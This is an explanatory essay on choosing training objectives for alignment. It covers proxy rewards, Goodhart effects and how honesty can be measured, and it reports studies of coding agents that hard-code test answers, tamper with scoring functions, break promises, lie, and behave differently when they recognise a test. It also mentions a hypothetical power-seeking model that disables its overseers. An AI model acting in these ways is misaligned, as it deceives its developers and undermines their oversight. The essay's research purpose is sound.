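# Choosing what a training or interpretability objective should optimise for when the goal is alignment

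## What a training objective is and what alignment asks of it

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve a score called the training objective. They call it a loss if they want it low and a reward if they want it high. An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers or users intend. Nobody knows how to compute a score for alignment, so developers train on scores they can compute, and which of these to use when the goal is alignment remains an open problem. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, face the same problem because they also train their tools on scores.

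The developers of a model that writes software want code that does what the user asked for, and an honest report of anything the model could not do. This is the target, meaning what they want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. To train the model, they set it thousands of programming problems, run automated tests on its answers and reward it when the tests pass. This is a task reward, a score for completing a task regardless of how the model did it. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise or report in place of the target. Developers want passed tests only as a means to working code. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix such means with what people want for its own sake.

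*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the proxy and the target in coding agents. The agents were given 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. Each visible test exercised one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. A second set of tests, hidden from the agents, combined the same features in single queries. This set was a held-out measure, which developers use only to check a system and never to train it. The gap between the two pass rates, Δ = s_visible − s_hidden, should be zero for a program that meets the specification. All the models could reach near-perfect scores on the visible tests, but gaps remained even for the strongest. In one case, an agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead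 of a working compiler.

The gap does not distinguish cheating from failure. Weaker models had larger gaps, as you would expect if they were simply worse at programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking (scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to reward). The distinction hardly matters for training, though, because the bad program earns the same reward either way.

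Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, isolated the cheating by making tests contradict the specification. For example, the specification might call for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. They told the models to put the specification first, so any pass was a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of one such set built from real software repairs, but only 2.9% of a comparable set built from self-contained puzzles. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR was estimating how long a task, in human working time, the model could handle. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored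 the cheating.

### How a score changes a network

Training for most language models starts with next-word prediction. The network reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of one). The loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If the text reads "return a +" and continues with "b", a network that gave "b" a probability of 0.20 has a loss of 1.61. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change for a slight change in each weight. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights and η is the step size. Afterwards the network might give "b" a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Training repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text.

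Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without giving it a correct answer to copy. The model writes a whole solution, a grader such as a test suite scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring solutions more probable. Suppose the model attempts one problem eight times and passes twice. With a reward R of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.25. A common method weights each attempt by its reward minus that average, so the update follows the mean of (R − 0.25) ∇log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to attempt y. The two passing attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If one passing attempt solves the problem and the other looks up the expected outputs in a table, both still get +0.75, because the weight depends only on the rewards.

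Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model, usually the same model before RL. The reward for an attempt y becomes R − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised the probability of the table lookup from 0.01 to 0.5, the logarithm is 3.9, and at β = 0.1 the penalty takes 0.39 off the reward of 1. An honest solution that had become fifty times more probable would lose the same amount, so the penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model but doesn't favour honest solutions over the lookup.

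Training an interpretability tool uses the same arithmetic but changes only the tool, so the model being studied behaves as it did before. Researchers usually run text through a finished model with its weights held fixed and record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally. The tool describes each list, a, as a combination of features, patterns that researchers take to stand for one concept each, and then uses that description to produce a reconstruction, â. The reconstruction loss, ‖a − â‖², measures the remaining error. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used kind of tool, minimise this loss together with a second term. The danger is that researchers come away with a false picture of the model, because they want to understand it and an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that they will.

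A probe is a small classifier that reads one property, such as falsehood, from activations. Researchers collect activations from statements they have labelled true or false. For each activation vector a, they compute a probability σ(w·a + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and they adjust w and b to lower the −log p loss on the labels. The labels are the proxy. People can label only statements whose truth they know, but they may most want to use the probe on statements whose truth they don't know.

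### Outer and inner alignment

A model rewarded for passing tests can fail to write honest code in two separate ways. The tests may reward bad work, or the tests may be sound and the model may still learn to pursue something else that coincided with passing them during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave these problems their usual names, outer and inner alignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means closing the gap between that objective and the goal the trained network pursues.

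Examples of outer failures are easy to find in coding. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes the basic one, in which a test suite accepts a patch that does not fix the reported fault. It also shows that repairing the test suite can be difficult. When language models wrote extra tests to block such patches, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the correct reference fix. An agent may also earn reward for a correct patch by finding the original developers' fix in leaked records and copying it, which no test of the finished program can detect. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes this as a false positive in behaviour, because the final patch is fine but the process that produced it was not legitimate debugging.

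Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner alignment with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, a rule that rewarded reaching anything red would have given identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may go to the doors or to the red objects, since the training scores are consistent with both. In the original definition, inner alignment concerns only networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by some internally represented goal. Many networks may not be optimisers in this sense, just as a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. The term is also used more loosely to cover any model whose behaviour follows something other than what the objective was meant to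 reinforce.

A trained model might be pursuing the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that targeted capability and included no safety training. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended conduct, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two versions of each copy on invented memos, articles and papers. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. Both versions then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could not succeed without breaking that promise.

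The copy from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. In this test, then, more RL went with greater dependence on beliefs about what the grader rewards. For harmless coding-style choices, the same trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. The method can also misidentify whom a model is trying to please. When the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, it identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but unproven.

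If the result holds up, better tests alone will not be enough. A grader-following model that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly gets full reward, so the training update does not correct it.

### Whether a loss can stand for a goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the question "is this objective aligned with our goal?" is badly formed. He says people use the word "loss" for four different things: the computation that runs during training and updates the network, the mathematical function about which one can prove theorems, something that "represents" a goal, and something an agent "wants" to be low. Turner keeps the first two uses and would give up the third. For the fourth, he asks whether the agent wants a small number in a particular memory register, accurate predictions of the world, or something else.

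Turner gives the example of a loss function that is supposedly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. This might mean that an agent can reach a low loss only by writing a good novel. It might mean that, in some idealised version of the learning problem, only the text of good novels minimises the function. Or it might mean that training a network with this loss, on certain data and in a certain way, produces a model that writes good novels when asked. Only the last claim is about the system that developers end up with. Turner wants developers to say directly how they want the model to think and act, and then explain why this loss, in this setup, should produce that.

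Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen the robot's habits of spotting and carrying rubbish, but the robot doesn't necessarily come to care about the button. He has since withdrawn one supporting argument, that a network early in RL would have no concept of reward for training to strengthen, because language models have read about reward before RL begins. He now thinks reward-directed motives are more likely than he did in 2022, but he regards the cheating that researchers have observed as models finding unintended solutions rather than pursuing reward for its own sake.

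The experiments do not settle this. Højmark and colleagues measure how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and their definition deliberately covers both a model that values approval for itself and one that uses it for some further end. Zhong and colleagues found that stricter wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. That result fits poorly with a fixed drive to pass tests, but it would fit a model that reads the wording as a clue to what the grader wants.

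The reply to Turner is that an objective, whatever it represents, still selects which models survive training. Gradient steps keep correcting behaviour that scores badly. If lookup tables score as well as real programs, the score won't cause training to remove them, and a developer can know this without a theory of the network's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* develops this idea by arguing that the patterns of thought most likely to drive a deployed model are those whose actions during training got them selected. Such a pattern might aim at reward itself, seek long-term power and play along to be deployed, or be a patchwork of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering users and hard-coding test answers. All three behave alike in training, but once deployed the power-seeker might disable its overseers, which the patchwork would be unlikely to attempt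 competently.

Turner responds to the selection argument that selecting for reward selects just as hard for everything that reliably accompanies reward. For example, evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who use contraception. The selection account can accommodate this point, since it already allows that different motives can lead to the same score. However, its author concedes that it leaves out what a model might come to want through reflection, which may be the dominant influence.

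"Choosing an objective" therefore means something different on each view. Someone who thinks that a loss can represent a goal looks for a function that gives its best score to the behaviour people want. For Turner, the developer is choosing a schedule of updates. That choice makes sense only together with the starting model and the training data, so an objective that suits one model could be wrong for another. On the selection view, the objective is a filter, and the developer should list the motives that could pass it, including the bad ones. Turner's criticism of the first view seems right as far as it goes. A developer can learn little about a network from knowing that the function has an ideal maximum if training has left the network short of that maximum, for reasons that the function does not capture. The selection view still gives developers a simple test to run early. If they can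 describe bad conduct that would score well, they should expect training on the objective to allow that conduct and perhaps to reinforce it.

### What would count as an answer

A solution to the open problem must state an objective with enough of its setting (the starting model, the data, the grader) for someone else to run it. For the coding model, "reward honest and correct work" does not qualify until someone specifies how the reward is computed.

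It would also need grounds for believing that optimising this objective yields an aligned system. This takes an argument about what kind of model the updates produce and, from that, how the model will behave when it isn't being graded. Some researchers write this argument out in advance as a "training story". A high score at the end of training can't replace the argument, because the memorised table scores highly too.

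It would also need a check whose result would be different if the grounds were false. Ordinary tests of behaviour can fail this condition. *From personas to intentions* raises the possibility that training improves a model's results on alignment evaluations without changing its motives. A grader-following coder would keep its promises in any evaluation that it believed rewarded honesty, as the late copy of o3 mostly did. A useful check therefore has to create a situation in which that model and an honest one would act differently, or find the difference in their activations.

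## Why alignment is hard to state as a measurable target

Any check for alignment needs a definition of alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that human values and intentions do not provide one, and divides the difficulty into three problems. The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will cause. The dynamic problem is that the target can change after someone has written it down.

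### Specifying the target

Even a narrow target can depend on a contested judgement. Großmann's example is an early attempt to remove gender bias from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Before they could score an embedding for bias, they had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning, and no measurement could have settled that. The same kind of choice arises for a coding model. A user who instructs it to "get the tests passing by tonight" presumably intends to have working software and also has an interest in not leaking customers' data. The model can satisfy the instruction, the intention or the interest and fail the other two. Where several people's wishes conflict, someone must also choose how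 to combine them.

To illustrate the epistemic problem, Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how proteins bind to each other. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help could now also serve harmful purposes. Even a careful rater would have rewarded the system for helping, because nobody knew about the pathogen.

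Developers could wait and judge a system by its results, but the verdict could then change long after the system acted. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time would have been pleased, but if transformers later caused severe harm, judging by outcomes would make the system misaligned in retrospect. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. This approach requires developers to fix the target before they see the outcome. Otherwise they can call almost any harm "unintended" and explain every failure as misalignment, and no evidence could refute that explanation.

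The dynamic problem is that social norms change and that AI systems may help to change them. Großmann calls the second effect performative target shift. Suppose a developer asks raters whether an assistant may cancel a user's subscription without asking first, and 30% approve. Three years later, when people are used to such assistants, 70% approve of the same conduct. A developer who treats approval as the target would count the increase as progress, even though the assistant's behaviour has not changed.

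How serious these problems are depends on the task. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a system whose goal was easy to formalise and directly concerned few people. Großmann also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A coding model's objective falls somewhere between AlphaFold's and "human values". Hardly any user wants a table of memorised answers instead of a compiler, and that is unlikely to change, so the normative and dynamic problems are fairly mild for coding. The epistemic problem is still severe, because someone has to find out what the model did and whether its report was honest.

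### Turning "be honest" into a number

Most people want a coding model to be honest and could say roughly what that means: it should report what it believes, including the bad news. Suppose a model writes file parsers and then reports on them to the user. The table below gives four invented reports and their scores on three measures of honesty. The measures are accuracy, which compares the report with the facts; ratings from people who see only the report; and an imaginary perfect probe, which detects every statement the model believes to be false.

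| What happened | Honest? | Accuracy | Human rating | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes the parser works and says so. It works. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model believes the parser works and says so. It is broken. | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The model believes the parser is broken but says it works. It is broken. | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The model has memorised the test inputs and says only that all the tests pass. They do. | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

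The average accuracy is 0.5, which happens to equal the share of honest reports, but accuracy misjudges two of the four reports because it penalises an honest mistake and rewards a misleading truth. Training on accuracy would also discourage the model from admitting ignorance. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.3 if it states the answer as fact and 0 if it says that it doesn't know.

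In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated accuracy from honesty by estimating what models believe. They used 1,500 examples built around checkable claims, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They asked a model about each claim several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they gave it a reason to say something else, such as a request for text an organisation could use to mislead the public, and counted a lie if its statement contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A developer who used accuracy as a proxy for honesty would have thought the larger models were becoming more honest. Among ten leading models, the rate of lying ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, though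 these models are now old and the rates matter less than the finding that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs is better than checking them against facts, but it still misses some dishonesty. Ren and colleagues compute honesty as one minus the share of lies and don't count evasion as lying, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. They also deliberately leave out lies of omission, so a model that mentioned the passing tests but not the memorised inputs would get a perfect score too. And if a model told the same lie under neutral questioning, they would record the lie as its belief.

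The human raters give the first three reports the same mark, including the lie, because all three have identical wording. Letting the raters run the parser would expose the broken ones, but it would also turn their ratings into another measure of accuracy. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post about tools that flag bad conduct in records of an agent's actions, makes the general point that a wrong answer might be deception or just a mistake. The difference lies in the agent, so raters may be unable to tell which it is from the record. Developers who trained on such ratings would be selecting for reports that sound candid.

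Training a probe to detect lies requires labels, and to label a report as a lie, researchers need to know what the model believed when it wrote it. They hoped to learn this from the probe, which reads the model's activations as well as its words. They can instead train the probe on plain factual statements and hope that the same pattern appears when a model writes something false about its own code. They can also usefully test it on cases where the model's knowledge is fairly clear, although they need a probe least in those cases. For example, METR found agents that tampered with the function scoring their work and could report afterwards that this was against the specification.

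Even the perfect probe in the table gives the last report the top score, because everything in it is true. Someone has to decide whether honesty requires the model to volunteer that it memorised the inputs. If it does, the developers need to specify what a candid report should disclose, which will differ from task to task. So the normative problem arises again even for honesty, a target that almost everyone accepts.

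### Whether anyone can measure the gap

LaCroix thinks troubles like these are unavoidable. To measure how far a proxy falls short of the target, you would have to formalise the target, and developers use proxies because they can't do that. If they had a reliable measure of the shortfall, they could use it to design a better proxy. He concludes that for sufficiently complex objectives, "measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle".

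Predictive policing is an example of a bad proxy. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which depend heavily on where the police already patrol. To measure the error in those records, a police force would need a record of the crimes that no officer saw, and if it had that record, it would train the software on it instead.

Measuring the gap between a proxy and its target exactly in every case is as hard as computing the target itself. Let T(x) be the true value of some conduct x, P(x) its proxy score, and g(x) = P(x) − T(x) the gap between them. Anyone who could compute g(x) for every x could also compute T(x) = P(x) − g(x).

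But developers don't need the exact gap in every case. The average of g over 200 carefully examined cases can show that a proxy is badly wrong without revealing T for the next case. In the policing example, a survey of crime victims in a few districts could show that arrests exaggerate the difference between them, but it wouldn't supply the street-by-street record that the software needs. SpecBench's hidden tests measured a gap for coding agents in much the same way. Making those tests visible could have produced a better proxy, but new hidden tests would then have been needed to measure the remaining gap. I think the part of LaCroix's argument that survives is that once developers put a measure of the gap into training, they need another measure for whatever gap is left.

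Sampling helps only if someone can judge the sampled cases, and judging a case is often easier than writing a general rule. A programmer who opens a 2,900-line table of memorised inputs can see that it is not a compiler, but might struggle to write a rule that catches every way of faking one. This reply to LaCroix works only where the judge is competent. It covers lookup tables and tampered scoring functions, and LaCroix allows that people may be able to check proxies for simple, well-specified tasks. It is weaker for fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a research plan is promising, which have no clear scoring rule and on which human judgement is unreliable. It fails for the drug company's proteins, because no examination at the time would have revealed the pathogen.

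Another reply is that a measure can be good enough to reject a model without being good enough to train on. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models but only 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change and leave the chance of alignment at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about how gradient descent would behave.

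*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to that post, disputes the general lesson. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developer should expect to train five or six to get one, and a single run might cost $10 billion. The runs also share designers and data, so each failure is a reason to think worse of the remaining ideas. And training on a test might make aligned models more common. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

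o(A | pass) = [P(pass | A) / P(pass | not A)] × o(A),

where A means "aligned" and o(A) is the odds before the test. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made every model pass, the test would become worthless, yet a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. Nobody has shown that training on a test has so large a benefit, but the formula does refute the claim that holding a test back is always better.

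The source of the test's 90% and 10% figures matters more for LaCroix's argument. Measuring how often misaligned models pass requires testing models already known to be misaligned. Researchers can create such models by planting flaws, but flaws that arise by accident may be harder to catch. The test also becomes much less useful as its figures worsen. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Developers can therefore use a crude measure to reject models, but they need independent evidence of how crude it is. LaCroix's practical advice to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs seems right, although his claim of impossibility is too strong.

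### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

The figures in the example also hold only if misaligned models behave normally during the test. Suppose half of them recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Then 55% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 15%.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 records from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. The researchers showed a model each record and asked it up to five questions about where the record came from. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to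 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. Using different records, Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since they asked the question outright. This limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Anthropic found separate evidence that models think about tests without prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

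Developers who read only what a model writes will miss much of this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found signs of awareness in the model's activations alone in 6.5% of turns, in its text alone in 0.8% and in both in 0.3%. Reading the text would therefore have caught about one in seven of the clear cases. A further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Measures can also disagree about the trend. Anthropic reported more voiced awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 than in its recent models, but *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, notes that results from the auditing tool Petri showed the opposite.

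A model's awareness of being tested matters for measurement only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence that it does. *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other evaluations. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic's other explanation is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real misuse. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The suppression also seems to have reduced voiced awareness more than unvoiced awareness, so the full effect of awareness could be larger.

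Rare failures would be a problem even if models never recognised a test. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. If users give the model ten million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 1,000 times a day. Großmann adds that a single failure could spread further if systems can copy themselves.

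OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. This is good evidence that Astra is better on this test, but weaker evidence that its failure rate in use is close to zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra still drew roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

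As a rule of thumb, if a model passes all of n independent tests, a developer can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the developer would need about three million passes and no failures, on tests that resemble real use and that the model does not recognise as tests.

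## What happens when a stand-in measure is optimised

Training a model to raise its score, unlike only testing it, can weaken the connection between the score and what the developer wants. This effect is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Optimising a flawed measure can still deliver most of what the developer wanted, or it can leave them worse off than before, depending mainly on what the errors in the measure are like. The law's best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is therefore too strong as a general rule.

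### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a coding model writes 1,000 programs for the same task and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Let V be the true value of a program, U its score and X the error, so that U = V + X. If V and X are independent and normal (bell-shaped) with mean zero, the average value of programs that score u is

E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

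This holds because, for normal variables, the average of V rises linearly with u, and the slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. The covariance equals var(V) because X is independent of V. If value and error both have a variance of 1, the slope is one half, so the developer should expect half of a high score to come from value and half from error.

The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning program scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. A developer who could see V directly would have chosen a program with a true value of about 3.24. With a million candidates, the winner would score about 6.9 and have a true value of about 3.4. Selecting from more candidates still increases the true value, but only by half as much as the score suggests.

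Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive a slightly more general version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They point out that the true value would always rise with the score if such noise were the only problem. In their experiments the true value eventually fell, so real proxies must have errors of another kind.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normal errors are almost never enormous, but a faulty grader might give some rare output a score far above what any program could earn on merit. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose this chance is 1/x³ for x above 1, and error and value are still independent. The highest scorer out of 10 programs then has a true value of a little over 1 on average, much as in the normal case. Out of 1,000 programs the average is about 0.4, and out of a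 million it is about 0.04. The largest of a million such errors is around 100, whereas hardly any program has a value above 5, so the highest scorer is almost always a program with a huge error and a roughly average true value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. As the developer raises the bar on U, the average V of the programs that clear it falls back to the average for all programs. The proof assumes that the error X is independent of V, that V has a finite mean and a tail sufficiently lighter than X's, and that X meets a condition slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, which power laws like 1/x³ satisfy. If X is independent of V but its tail falls faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the programs that clear the bar instead grows without limit as the bar rises.

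### What a KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty discourages a model from departing from its reference model, but when scores have a heavy tail, the penalty for producing extremely high scores much more often can be tiny. Under the 1/x³ tail, the reference model produces outputs that score above 1,000 about once in a billion attempts, and these outputs score 1,500 on average. If training raises their frequency to once in a hundred attempts, the average score rises by 15 and the KL divergence is only about 0.15. Raising the frequency of outputs that score above a million from once in 10¹⁸ attempts to once in 100,000 also adds 15, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed, as in the first example, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 56.

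Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy (a rule for choosing outputs) earns an average reward as high as you like while diverging as little as you like from the reference model. If true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference model can achieve hardly any more true value than that model does, so nearly all the extra reward is error.

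Training may not find such a policy. Under an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together, so true value could grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. To make its hacks more extreme while staying at that level, a model must either hack less often or let its ordinary answers get worse, and it loses less reward by letting them get worse. This argument is based on a toy model rather than a proof.

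A bounded reward removes the danger that a model will find and exploit a freakishly high score. A test suite that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, for example, can never give more than 1. But capping the reward can misstate the goal. A trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to treat a huge gain or loss differently from one that just reaches the limit.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. The researchers then searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a divergence of more than 13 and added less than 0.03 to the reward, so heavy tails were probably not a problem for these models.

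Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome if the error depends on the value. Suppose a grader scores excellent and terrible programs exactly, but its scores for mediocre ones, those with V between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The grader is unbiased at every level of quality, yet a score of 6 will almost always belong to a mediocre program with a large positive error, because programs with a true value of 6 are far rarer. However high the developer sets the threshold, the average V above it never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall. The memorised tables that coding agents write are another case, because the program that causes the grader's error is also a bad one.

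### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a true reward of 1 for each room it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because a higher proxy score then means at least one more counted room, which offsets the loss if the kitchen is left uncleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both of the other rooms.

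Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. If the available policies include all small variations around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This holds even if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists, but language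 model training isn't limited to such a list, because it can adjust the model's probabilities by any small amount.

The definition is strict, however, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that a proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy. They define hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars behave like human drivers. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed,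 the cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the change in true reward:

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

ΔV and ΔU are the changes in true and proxy reward relative to the reference policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the reference policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy has risen by one standard deviation and χ² is 1, then the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound also requires that the reference policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy does.

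The χ² divergence penalises rare hacks much more heavily than KL. In the heavy-tail example, moving from scores above 1,000 to scores above a million cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003, but it would raise χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million. It also matters whether the penalty compares the policies' actions or the situations they reach. In a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetic patients, a policy that chose slightly lower doses stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, yet the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the policy reaches detects this drift.

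In the traffic task, the reference policy had a true reward of −2.28. Training on the proxy with no penalty lowered it to −57.38, while the best χ² penalty on situations and actions raised it to −1.15 (all in thousands, higher being better). The choice of penalty mattered less with language models. The reference model scored 16.37 and unpenalised training lowered this to 9.16, while the usual KL penalty gave 16.81 and χ² gave 16.94. For a chatbot that writes one answer, penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this distinction to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

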